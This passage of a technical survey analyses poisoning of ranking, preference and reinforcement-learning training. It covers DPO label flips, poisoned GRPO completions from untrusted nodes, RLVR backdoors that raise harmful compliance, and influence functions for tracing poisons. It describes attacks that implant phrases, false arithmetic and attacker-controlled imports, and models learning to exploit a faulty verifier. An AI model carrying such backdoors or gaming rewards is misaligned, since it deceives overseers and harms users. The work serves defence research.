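Experiments on poisoned rankings mostly study how an attacker can supply false data and rarely isolate the effect of the loss. Search engines often learn from clicks, and *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) describes malicious users who click on irrelevant documents so that the system learns to rank them highly. In *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (2023), malicious users made up 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of participants in a system that trains on many users' devices. Ranking quality fell as their share rose. When honest users clicked without error, the attack needed more malicious users to succeed. Both works used simulated clicks.

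Attackers of recommender systems usually create fake users. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) notes that early attacks, which gave random or average ratings and ignored the system's design, performed poorly. Later attackers optimised the ratings for a particular type of recommender. Other systems build a single ranking from comparisons between pairs of items. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (2022) notes that this happens in one step with no standard test afterwards, so poor test results can't reveal that someone altered the comparisons.

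Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses comparisons, training a language model on pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as better. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the first of two items wins with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the items' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that the model behind ListMLE reduces to this one when a list has only two items. The DPO loss is decomposable over pairs, so a poisoned pair doesn't displace another.

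Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use this property to build a defence. They analyse a simplified model whose scores are fixed features multiplied by adjustable parameters. Let v be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected response, z the model's current margin between them, and β a constant. The pair's gradient is β(σ(z) − 1)v. If an attacker swaps the two responses, it becomes βσ(z)v. The change is

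βσ(z)v − β(σ(z) − 1)v = βv

This doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so a defender can calculate the most harm that each flip could do before training starts. The defence, Trim-K, discards the K pairs with the largest values. Flipping a label reverses v but doesn't change its length, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't change which pairs the defender discards. An attacker who could add pairs might fill some of the K places with decoys, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

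A model can learn poisoned preferences without often acting on them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that when 10 per cent of the training pairs were poisoned, the models preferred the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but the attack had limited success. The paper suggests that this is because DPO only widens the gap between two responses and doesn't directly make the preferred one more likely.

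There is less evidence on listwise losses. No experiment seems to have inserted items into ListMLE's training lists, varied the inserted items' ranks and measured the other items' scores after training. Such a test would need a control model trained on the same data with a pairwise or pointwise loss.

### Replacing the cutoff with a smooth weight

With hard selection, a small change in one example's loss can change the update abruptly. If the poison's loss in the batch of six falls from just above 0.9 to just below it, the poison's weight goes from zero to one and D's goes from one to zero. Differentiable sorting makes this change gradual. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (2020) applies it to least trimmed squares, the trimmed loss for regression, with a setting ε that controls the smoothness. As ε increases from near zero to very large values, the method changes from the usual trimming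 to ordinary least squares, which has no protection against outliers.

A simpler rule illustrates how smoothing affects a poison. It gives each example the weight 1/(1 + exp((ℓ − c)/0.3)), with c chosen so that the weights in the batch add up to four.

| Example | Loss | Hard weight, before and after poisoning | Soft weight, before and after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 → 1 | 0.98 → 0.93 |
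| B | 0.3 | 1 → 1 | 0.96 → 0.88 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 → 1 | 0.91 → 0.73 |
| D | 0.9 | 1 → 0 | 0.79 → 0.50 |
| E | 1.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.33 → 0.12 |
| F (replaced) | 2.4 | 0 → none | 0.02 → none |
| Poison | 0.4 | none → 1 | none → 0.84 |

D keeps more than half of its earlier weight, but every other clean example loses some. Together they lose 0.84, compared with 1 under hard selection, so smoothing mainly spreads the displacement across examples rather than reducing it. An auditor who removed the poison would find a small change in every example's contribution instead of one large change. Smoothing also admits some poisons that hard trimming would exclude, since an example with a loss of 1.5 gets a third of the full weight in the clean batch.

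Smooth weights might also help attackers. Hard ranks are piecewise constant, so a slight change to a poison usually leaves every rank the same, and an attacker using gradients to improve the poison gets no information from the ranks. Soft ranks supply a gradient, and the attacker could use them as a stand-in even if the victim trains with a hard cutoff.

Hard trimming did well on all three regression datasets in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, so smoothing isn't always necessary for accuracy. In the closest comparison under attack, Chenye Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K, which discards high-impact pairs, against a soft version that only reduces their weight. Hard trimming helped most when the attacker flipped mainly those pairs, while the soft version gave a more gradual trade-off between resisting the attack and keeping clean data. Both versions use scores fixed before training,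 so the comparison doesn't measure what happens when a poisoned example can change the ranks of other examples.

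## Poisoned completions in group-normalised reinforcement learning

Poisoned captions, passages and ranked items come from a dataset that exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes most of its own training text, but an attacker can still supply prompts, corrupt the scoring or insert completions written elsewhere. How much a poisoned completion changes the model depends on the scores of the other completions of the same prompt.

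### How GRPO works

The most widely used algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out in 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, a training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G completions, often 8 or 16.
2. A verifier gives each completion a reward rᵢ. For a maths problem, the verifier is usually a program that compares the final answer with an answer key and returns 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).
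3. The training program computes each completion's group-relative advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r))/std(r).
4. It moves the parameters in the direction

g = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ · (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ∇log π(yᵢₜ)

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens (words or word pieces) in completion i, and π(yᵢₜ) is the probability the model assigned to token t given the tokens before it. The same Aᵢ multiplies every token's gradient, whether the token belongs to the decisive step or to an irrelevant remark.

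Because each completion's advantage Aᵢ depends on the whole group's rewards, removing one completion changes the weight of all the others. Attribution methods for reinforcement learning have to account for this. The version of REINFORCE described in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2026) has no such coupling, because it counts every success as +1 and every failure as −1, regardless of the rest of the group.

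If all rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the group succeeds, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Gu and colleagues use this to write the advantages as

A(success) = (1−p)/√(p(1−p)) = √((1−p)/p)

A(failure) = −√(p/(1−p))

### The total pull of the poisons

Suppose poisons make up a share p of the group and earn a reward of 1, while all the honest completions earn 0. This can happen when a problem is still too hard for the model. Multiplying each poison's advantage by the poisons' share gives their total pull on the update:

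p · √((1−p)/p) = √(p(1−p))

As the share of poisoned completions in a group grows, the advantage of each one shrinks. Their combined pull peaks at 0.5 when half the group is poisoned, but it already reaches 0.4 when a fifth is poisoned. The table compares GRPO with a version that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and with REINFORCE, which uses fixed scores.

| Poisoned share | Advantage of each poison in GRPO | Total pull, GRPO | Total pull, no division | Total pull, fixed scores |
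|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 3.32 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Changing the step size multiplies every value in a column by the same factor, so the useful comparison is between rows within each column. One poisoned completion in a group of 12 has 55 per cent of the greatest possible pull under GRPO, but only 31 per cent of the greatest possible pull when the division by the group's standard deviation is removed.

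Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a more general identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Leaving aside the division by length, the update from a group of G completions with k successes is exactly √(k(G−k))/G times the difference between the average gradient of the successes and that of the failures. The two averages therefore have equal and opposite weights in the update.

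Correct honest completions weaken the influence of poisoned ones. If a quarter of the group is poisoned and half of the honest completions are correct, 62.5 per cent of the group earns a reward. Each rewarded completion then has an advantage of 0.77, and the poisoned completions' total pull is 0.19, down from 0.43 when no honest completion is correct. It falls to 0.07 when 90 per cent of the honest completions are correct, and to zero when all of them are.

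### Attacks by untrusted nodes

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) presents the first attacks on GRPO training shared among computers whose operators don't trust one another. These computers, or nodes, exchange completions as plain text. Each node then computes the rewards and updates its own model as if that model had written every completion the node received.

In the horizontal arrangement, every node contributes some of the completions for every prompt. In the vertical arrangement, each node chooses its own prompts and supplies the whole group of completions for each. A malicious node in the vertical arrangement can therefore also deliberately add failing completions to keep the poisoned ones at about half of the group, where they have the most influence.

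The attacks start from solutions that earn the full reward and change something the reward doesn't measure. The researchers used three honest nodes and one malicious node, so 25 per cent of the completions were malicious. Each step used 32 prompts with 12 completions each. The researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, using Qwen-2.5 on GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, for mathematics and Qwen2.5-Coder on OpenMathInstruct for coding. The table gives averages over five runs of 100 steps.

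| Attack | Arrangement | What the honest models learned to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text injection | Horizontal | Open their reasoning with a set phrase | Almost 100%, within 40 steps |
| Equation manipulation | Vertical | Write that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% |
| Code injection | Horizontal | Import a library that an attacker could control | Over 50% |
| Denial of service | Vertical | Write needlessly long solutions | Length more than doubled |

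When the share of malicious nodes became very small, text injection stopped working in the horizontal arrangement, but equation manipulation in the vertical arrangement remained almost as effective. The formula predicts this difference, because having fewer malicious nodes reduces the number of poisoned completions per group only in the horizontal arrangement. However, the two tests used different attacks, so the arrangement may not explain the whole difference.

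Models with 3 billion parameters were also vulnerable, but most attacks took longer to succeed. Blagoev and colleagues attribute the delay to better honest completions, which fits the calculation above. Penalising the model for drifting from its starting point gave little protection and slowed honest learning. Hiding the answer key didn't help either, because attackers could generate several solutions and use the most common answer.

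In the first of two defences tested, each node uses its own copy of the model to check that every token in an incoming completion is among the 50 most likely at that point. This stopped text and code injection but not equation manipulation, because "5" is likely enough to pass the check after "2 + 2 =".

In the second, a separate 14-billion-parameter model judges each completion and sets the reward to zero if it finds anything malicious. This also stopped text and code injection. Equation manipulation succeeded until about step 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. Group normalisation helps explain the reversal. Suppose three poisoned and three honest completions in a group of 12 earn rewards, giving each of the six an advantage of 1.00. If the judge rejects the poisoned completions, their advantage falls to −0.58 and that of the three honest ones rises to 1.73. Because the poisoned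 completions now have a negative advantage, training pushes the model away from them instead of ignoring them.

Neither defence stopped the denial-of-service attack. The attacker queried the trained model 80 times per question and submitted the longest completion with the highest reward, so the text was correct and came from the right model. Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting completion length to suit the task. The judge accepted less than 4 per cent of the poisons in a separate test, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions. The attackers did not try to evade either defence.

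*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a real training run that used untrusted nodes, with validators to check computation, sampling and data. Requiring proof that the trained model generated each completion should prevent nodes from submitting text pasted from elsewhere. A node could still generate many completions and submit the longest, unless the system also fixed the random seed for each one.

### Whole-completion credit and group normalisation

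Blagoev and colleagues trace the vulnerability to giving every token in a completion the same reward or penalty. This can happen without a group. Under REINFORCE, a poisoned completion with a correct answer scores +1, and so does every word of the inserted phrase. An ideal per-token reward would give the phrase no credit, even in GRPO. Whole-completion credit therefore allows training to reinforce the malicious text, and group normalisation determines how strongly that text affects training.

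If the model generated all the completions, subtracting a baseline such as the mean reward doesn't change the average direction of the update. This isn't guaranteed when some completions come from outside. With fixed scores, a 25 per cent share of successful poisoned completions keeps a pull of 0.25 on the update, however well the unpoisoned completions do. Subtracting the group mean makes that pull fade as the unpoisoned completions improve, so in this respect the coupling protects the model.

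Using the group mean as a baseline can do harm when rewards have more than two levels. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoRPO* that a wrong answer gets a positive advantage if the rest of its group scores lower. With rewards of −2, −2, −2 and −1, the answer scoring −1 has an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone correct answer among four under 0/1 rewards. They propose stopping the baseline from falling below a minimum threshold for correctness. Without such a floor, a poisoned completion with a mediocre reward could still be reinforced because the others in its group score lower.

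Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens small minorities. Without this step, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, the poisons' total pull is p(1−p). Poisons that make up a fifth of the group then have 64 per cent of the greatest possible pull, compared with 80 per cent under GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that division inflates the advantages in lopsided groups, such as one split seven to one. This is true of individual completions (a lone success among eight has an advantage of 2.65), but Bay and Yearick's identity shows that the whole update is still largest for an even split. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which all the rewards are equal. This could help an attacker slightly, because one successful poison among honest failures makes DAPO keep a group it would otherwise discard.

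Nobody appears to have repeated the node attacks without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The formulas predict that omitting this division would help only modestly. When a quarter of the group is poisoned and the honest completions fail, the pull would be 75 per cent of its maximum instead of 87 per cent.

### When centralised training has an entry point

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO gives preference poisoners "no injection surface". In centralised GRPO, the model writes the completions and a rule scores them, so no human preferences enter training. The researchers exclude the node attacks because they assume a trusted compute provider.

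The argument is sound under those assumptions, but the paper does not test it, because its experiments cover other algorithms. In one experiment, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the refusal examples used for fine-tuning and 1 per cent of the preference pairs used for DPO gave a 100 per cent attack success rate on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A developer who used GRPO with a reward model trained on human preferences would reintroduce the preference labels.

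Centralised training can also include completions from outside. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) adds a stronger model's solutions to each group, where they get a higher advantage as long as the trained model's own attempts fail. *MOER* (2026) builds on this method. Solutions poisoned by an attacker would enter the group much as a malicious node's completions do in the horizontal arrangement. No published work seems to have tested this attack.

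In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) successfully poisoned training by adding 200 prompts, about 2 per cent of the training data, without changing the verifier. Each prompt combined a checkable problem with a harmful request so that a refusal earned no reward. The model wrote every completion itself, and the verifier marked the answers to the problems correctly.

After training on poisoned mathematics data, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model complied with 67.1 per cent of harmful requests that carried the trigger, compared with 15.6 per cent after training on clean data. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the figures were 75.7 and 10.7 per cent. Behaviour without the trigger hardly changed. As in the attacks on CLIP, the same number of poisons worked about equally well in datasets of different sizes. But the trigger consists of long instructions, which makes it easier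 to detect than a short phrase.

Guo and colleagues chose the prompts on which stand-in models' rewards varied most. Without this selection, the success rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 64.5 to 47.8 per cent. This fits the identity above, since a group with equal rewards produces no update in GRPO. But it doesn't show that GRPO is especially vulnerable, because prompts that a model always solves or always fails also produce no update on average under REINFORCE.

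The answer to the dispute therefore depends on who writes the prompts, who generates the completions and what produces the rewards. Centralised training with a rule-based verifier keeps out poisoned preferences but does not protect against poisoned prompts.

### Wrong rewards

An attacker can also corrupt the rewards, and verifiers make plenty of mistakes unaided. Suppose a verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, at random. The average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

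J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that random reward errors multiply Dr. GRPO's average update by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. If both rates are 20 per cent, the average update is 60 per cent of its normal size. The paper also shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards adds a further effect. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that as long as J is positive, random errors mainly change how long training takes.

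The effect of reward errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or individual rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which flipping every reward in up to 15 per cent of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10 per cent of individual rewards lowered it by between 3.0 and 4.7 points. Group normalisation may explain the difference. If every reward in a group is equal, flipping all of them still produces no update, and Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight have equal rewards on a large set of maths problems. Flipping one reward in a group of eight failures, however, gives a wrong answer an advantage of 2.65.

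Errors that the model can learn to trigger do much more damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly correct solutions, and progress stalled. When it was "python", they learned to write imitation code with arbitrary results. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3 per cent with "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent with "python", compared with 85.6 per cent for a correct verifier. The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome, since training could collapse even when the model rarely used the word at first. Results were similar with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division is not the main cause.

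Random errors also don't represent wrong answer keys well, because a wrong key rewards the same mistake every time the prompt appears. An attacker who edited the key could reward a mistake just as consistently. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that DAPO's group filtering didn't outperform plain GRPO on truly noisy data. Gupta and Joshi summarise results in which wrong keys taken from the model's own mistakes lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points when they affected 10 per cent of the data, and by 9.8 points when they affected all of it.

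A correction that only shifts and rescales the rewards doesn't help if it is applied before GRPO normalises them, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels both changes. The corrections in the survey are therefore applied after normalisation. They assume that errors are random, and nobody has tested them against errors that a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested any defence against such errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

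## Influence functions when one example sits in many loss terms

An investigator who suspects that a few examples poisoned a model can look for them with influence functions, which estimate how removing one training example would change the model, without retraining it. The classical version assumes a decomposable loss, which is a sum of terms that each depend on one example. Contrastive and ranking losses do not have this form, and on them the classical version can miss nearly half of an example's effect or get its direction wrong.

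### The classical influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where they measure how far one odd observation can shift an estimate. They date back to at least 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to machine learning in 2017, as Deng and colleagues recount. The derivation starts by giving each example's term an adjustable weight wᵢ:

L(θ, w) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

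Ordinary training has every weight at 1, and setting wᵢ to 0 removes example i. The weights can also take values in between, so it makes sense to ask how the trained parameters respond to a slight change in one of them. Let θ̂(w) be the parameters that minimise the weighted loss. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

Σⱼ wⱼ ∇ℓ(θ̂(w); zⱼ) = 0

This holds for any choice of weights, so the left side doesn't change when wᵢ does. But wᵢ affects it in two ways, directly through example i's own term and indirectly by moving θ̂. At w = 1, the two effects must cancel:

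∇ℓ(θ̂; zᵢ) + H · dθ̂/dwᵢ = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the derivative gives −H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ̂; zᵢ). Removal lowers wᵢ from 1 to 0, which reverses the sign, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is

θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ ≈ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂; zᵢ)

The gradient measures how strongly the example pulled on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small pull moves the parameters a long way. Multiplying the parameter change by the gradient of some output f, such as the loss on a test image, gives an estimate of the change in f.

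A one-parameter model shows the size of the error. Suppose θ estimates the average of 1, 2 and 6 by minimising the sum of half the squared distance to each number. The minimum is at 3, the Hessian is 3, and the gradient of the last term is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 lowers the estimate by 1, but it actually falls by 1.5, from 3 to 1.5. The prediction is too small because it uses the curvature of three terms when only two remain. With a thousand numbers, this error would be only 0.1% of the actual change.

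### No single term holds the example

No weight in InfoNCE removes pair 3 from the first section's batch of three. Setting the weight on the pair's own term to zero leaves caption 3 in the denominators for images 1 and 2. Removing the pair lowers the total loss by 0.428, of which the pair's own term accounts for 0.240. The terms for images 1 and 2 account for 0.094 each, so an estimate based only on the pair's own term misses 44 per cent of the change.

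The loss in Cox regression has terms only for recorded deaths, so a patient who was still alive when observation ended appears only in other patients' terms. An influence estimate that uses only a patient's own term therefore gives this patient an influence of exactly zero. But such patients can be influential. Deng and colleagues list the five most influential training patients for each of two test patients in METABRIC, a survival dataset. For one test patient, three of the five, including the most influential, had no recorded death.

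To see how typical the 44 per cent is, we can bound the share of the total effect that own-term estimates omit across a whole batch. If pₖₙ is the probability that image k's softmax gives to caption n, removing pair n lowers image k's loss by −log(1 − pₖₙ). Over all the wrong captions in row k, these reductions add up to at most the row's own loss, −log pₖₖ, because the product of the factors 1 − pₖₙ is at least 1 − Σpₖₙ, which equals pₖₖ. Across the batch, the omitted effects therefore can't exceed the included ones, so the estimates omit at most half of the total.

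In the batch of three, own-term estimates miss 48 per cent of the total over all three pairs. If many weak negatives share the remaining probability, the missed share is about 28 per cent when the true partner has a probability of 0.1, and 49 per cent when it has 0.9. The missed share therefore grows as the model improves. A larger batch doesn't necessarily reduce it, because a pair has less effect on each denominator but appears in more of them.

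However, the error has no such limit for gradients, which determine the parameters. Suppose the model has a parameter that raises caption 3's scaled similarity to every image by the same amount. In the image-to-text direction, pair 3's own term has a slope of −0.213 with respect to this parameter, because a higher value raises the probability of matching image 3 to its caption. The terms for images 1 and 2 have slopes of +0.090 each, because the same change raises the probability of wrongly matching them to caption 3. Pair 3's full contribution to the gradient is therefore −0.033, and its own term overstates the size of this contribution by a factor of more than six. If images 1 and 2 had scaled similarities of 0.5 to caption 3 instead of 0, the full contribution would be +0.067, and pair 3's own term would have the wrong sign.

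### The Versatile Influence Function

Deng and colleagues replace the weights with a presence vector b, which has a 1 for each example in the dataset and a 0 for each one left out. The loss becomes a function L(θ, b), and the only requirement is that a program can compute it for the full dataset and for the dataset without the example. The leave-one-out effect is then

θ̂(1₋ᵢ) − θ̂(1)

where 1 is the vector of all ones and 1₋ᵢ has a zero in position i. This definition works equally well for a patient, a web page in many ranked lists or a person in a social network. But the entries of b have no values between 0 and 1, so the classical derivation can't start. Nothing in the Cox loss says what it would mean for seven-tenths of a patient to be at risk.

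To get round this, the researchers went back to a more general definition from statistics. It treats an estimate as a function T of the whole data distribution P and asks how T changes as P moves slightly towards another distribution Q:

IF = lim (ε→0) [ T((1 − ε)P + εQ) − T(P) ] / ε

This definition doesn't mention individual loss terms, but working out the limit takes a separate derivation for each loss. Reid and Crepeau did this for Cox regression in 1985. The Versatile Influence Function (VIF) avoids the limit by taking the whole step at once. It sets P to the full dataset, Q to the dataset without example i, and ε to 1. This leads to

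θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ ≈ H⁻¹ [ ∇L(θ̂, 1) − ∇L(θ̂, 1₋ᵢ) ]

Deng and colleagues multiply the right side by −n, where n is the number of examples, to match the convention in statistics. This reverses the sign but leaves the relative sizes of the influences unchanged.

In practice, a program computes the loss with and without the example, using the same trained parameters, and subtracts the second value from the first. Terms the example doesn't affect cancel out. The program then takes the gradient of the difference and multiplies it by the inverse Hessian. Standard machine-learning libraries compute the gradient automatically, so nobody has to derive a new formula for each loss.

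At a minimum, the first gradient in the formula is zero, which leaves −H⁻¹∇L(θ̂, 1₋ᵢ). This is one step of Newton's method towards the minimum of the loss without the example, except that the curvature comes from the full dataset. When 6 is removed from the average of 1, 2 and 6, the step is again a fall of 1, while the actual fall is 1.5.

With a decomposable loss, every term except ℓ(θ; zᵢ) cancels in the subtraction, so VIF reduces exactly to the classical formula. For pair 3, the loss difference is the full 0.428, and the slope with respect to caption 3's similarity is the full −0.033.

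For Cox regression, Deng and colleagues prove that the difference between VIF and Reid and Crepeau's 1985 formula shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the influence itself, on their scale, stays about the same size. The difference arises because VIF removes the patient from the denominators completely, while the 1985 formula is based on an infinitesimal change. The proof assumes a linear model, bounded patient data, no two deaths at the same moment, and some chance that each kind of patient remains under observation until a fixed final time. It compares two approximations, so it doesn't show how close either is to retraining.

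Subtracting losses would also help with other coupled losses, though the experiments with VIF don't cover them. In the trimmed batch of six, a poison with a loss of 0.4 displaced example D from the four that training kept. Removing the poison brings D back, so the summed gradients with and without the poison differ by g_poison − g_D, while an own-term estimate includes only g_poison.

Suppose one completion in a GRPO group of four succeeds. Removing it leaves three equal rewards, so the group's entire update disappears, including the part that makes the three failures less likely. The rest of the formula doesn't apply to GRPO, because the model generates new completions at every step and training has no fixed dataset whose loss it minimises.

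### How closely VIF matches retraining

Deng and colleagues tested VIF on Cox regression, ListMLE and DeepWalk, which learns an embedding for each node in a network. DeepWalk takes random walks through the network and uses a contrastive loss to pull together the embeddings of nodes that appear near each other in a walk. The researchers removed one object at a time, retrained, and measured the change in a chosen output, such as a test patient's predicted risk or the loss on a test query. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between these changes and VIF's estimates. As a reference, they repeated the retraining with a different random seed and correlated the two sets of results.

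| Data and loss | Objects removed, one at a time | VIF and retraining | Two retraining runs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC, Cox | 1,217 patients | 0.997 | 0.997 | 593× |
| SUPPORT, Cox | 5,677 patients | 0.943 | 0.955 | 1,097× |
| Karate, DeepWalk | 34 people | 0.407 | 0.419 | 1.87× |
| Mediamill, ListMLE | 101 labels | 0.823 | 0.999 | 20× |
| Delicious, ListMLE | 100 labels | 0.906 | 0.999 | 236× |

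VIF performs very well on Cox regression, and on SUPPORT it took 12 seconds, compared with almost four hours for retraining. The ranking results don't support Deng and colleagues' claim that VIF also matches retraining in the other settings. On Mediamill, VIF's correlation with retraining was 0.823, which leaves about a third of the variance in the retraining results unexplained. Random noise can't account for this, because two retraining runs agreed almost perfectly. The gap may arise because each label stays in the denominator for every query until the correct ranking has placed it, so removing one of only 101 labels is a large change for a method that takes a single step.

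On Karate, a network of 34 members of a karate club, VIF came close to the reference value, which is the correlation between two retraining runs. That correlation is only 0.419, so either run accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variance in the other. An estimate could also exceed the reference. If the noise in the two runs is independent and equally large, a noise-free estimate could have a correlation of up to √0.419, or about 0.65, with a single run. Averaging several retraining runs for each person would give a clearer target.

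A test with a small neural network confirms that VIF can correlate with retraining slightly more strongly than two retraining runs correlate with each other. With a two-layer network in place of the linear Cox model for METABRIC, the two correlations were 0.238 and 0.219, both far below the 0.997 for the linear model. At least in single runs, the randomness of training the network mostly obscured the effect of removing one patient.

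Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all ten times too small would still have a correlation of 1 with the true values. In the Karate heat maps, VIF identified the most and least influential people well but was noisier in between, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute values tended to be wrong. VIF is therefore better suited to choosing which examples to investigate than to estimating how much harm one of them did.

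Karate also had by far the smallest speed-up, partly because the random walks took time. The most influential people were hubs on the shortest path between the two people in a test pair, and removing a hub changes which other people appear together in the walks. Here, examples are coupled through the way the training pairs are constructed as well as through the loss.

All these models were tiny compared with a standard CLIP model, which has more than a hundred million parameters. The DeepWalk embeddings had two dimensions, and the ranking models were linear, with inputs compressed to eight numbers. Computing the neural network's full Hessian ran out of memory at 41,000 parameters, when the matrix has about 1.7 billion entries. Two methods that compute the inverse Hessian's product with a gradient without storing the matrix handled 82,000 parameters in under three minutes, but on the small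 network their estimates' correlations with the retraining results were about 0.20.

### Separating the two roles of a pair

VIF gives one figure for a pair's total influence. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (Xie, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Extended Influence Function for Contrastive Loss (ECIF), which estimates two effects of an image–caption pair separately. The pair acts as a positive in its own loss terms and as a negative in every other row of the batch.

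The positive part is the classical calculation, with a weight on the pair's own two terms, one in each direction of the loss. For the negative part, Xie and colleagues multiply the pair's exponentials in the other rows by a number ζ. If s now stands for similarities already divided by the temperature, the loss for image k becomes

Lₖ(ζ) = −sₖₖ + log[ Σ(j≠n) exp(sₖⱼ) + ζ exp(sₖₙ) ]

Setting ζ to 1 gives the original loss, and setting it to 0 removes caption n from the row. Unlike an entry in a presence vector, ζ can take any value in between, so the loss has a derivative. At ζ = 1 it is

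dLₖ/dζ = exp(sₖₙ) / Σⱼ exp(sₖⱼ) = pₖₙ

To first order, then, removing caption n lowers image k's loss by the softmax probability of that caption. The exact reduction is

−log(1 − pₖₙ) = pₖₙ + pₖₙ²/2 + pₖₙ³/3 + …

For caption 3 in image 1's row, the first-order value is 0.090 and the exact value is 0.094. With both rows and the pair's own term included, the first-order estimate of pair 3's effect on the total loss is 0.420, and the exact effect is 0.428. The estimated slope with respect to caption 3's similarity is less accurate, at −0.049 compared with an exact value of −0.033. Two large contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel in this slope, so a small error in one causes a large relative error in the result.

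The approximation gets worse as the negative gets harder:

| Softmax probability of the removed caption | First-order fall in the row's loss | Exact fall | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.5% |
| 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 28% |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 2.303 | 61% |

The corresponding gradient is too small by a factor of 1 − pₖₙ, so it is one tenth of the correct size for a negative with a probability of 0.90. The approximation is very good for most negatives in a large batch because their probabilities are tiny. It is worst for the few hard negatives that receive most of the repulsive gradient, especially at a low temperature.

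The formula for the negative part also appears to contain an error. An online summary of the published version of *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* gives the inverse of the ratio above, Σⱼ exp(sₖⱼ)/exp(sₖₙ), or 1/pₖₙ. For caption 3 in image 1's row, this is 11.1, more than ten times the total loss of the batch. The inverse ratio is largest for the easiest negatives, which matter least. Its gradient, −∇pₖₙ/pₖₙ², points in the opposite direction from the correct gradient and, for this caption, is 123 times as long.

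The paper's poster describes the expansion at ζ = 1 but doesn't give the result. The inverse ratio may be a misprint that isn't in the code used for the experiments. Anyone implementing ECIF should derive the term themselves instead of copying it.

Xie and colleagues build two scores from ECIF. The first estimates how removing a pair would change the loss on a trusted validation set, which helps find mismatched pairs. The second traces a wrong prediction back to training pairs. A pair can score highly for a particular error just because removing it would move the parameters a long way, so the second score limits the size of that move. It also lets the weights on the pair's positive and negative effects vary independently.

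This score ranks pairs by how much of the test example's gradient lies in the plane spanned by the two influence vectors. Deleting a pair removes both effects together, so the score doesn't correspond to any deletion. A high score means that some reweighting of the pair could change the wrong prediction, but deleting the pair might not.

### What near-equal accuracies can show

Xie and colleagues tested ECIF by fine-tuning CLIP on small image datasets and then removing 10 per cent of the training data. They compared a model retrained on the remaining data with one made by adjusting the original parameters by ECIF's estimate. On Food101, a set of food photographs, the retrained model was 84.93 per cent accurate and the adjusted one 84.87 per cent. They present this close match as evidence that ECIF approximates retraining faithfully. The adjustment took 437 seconds and retraining took 875.

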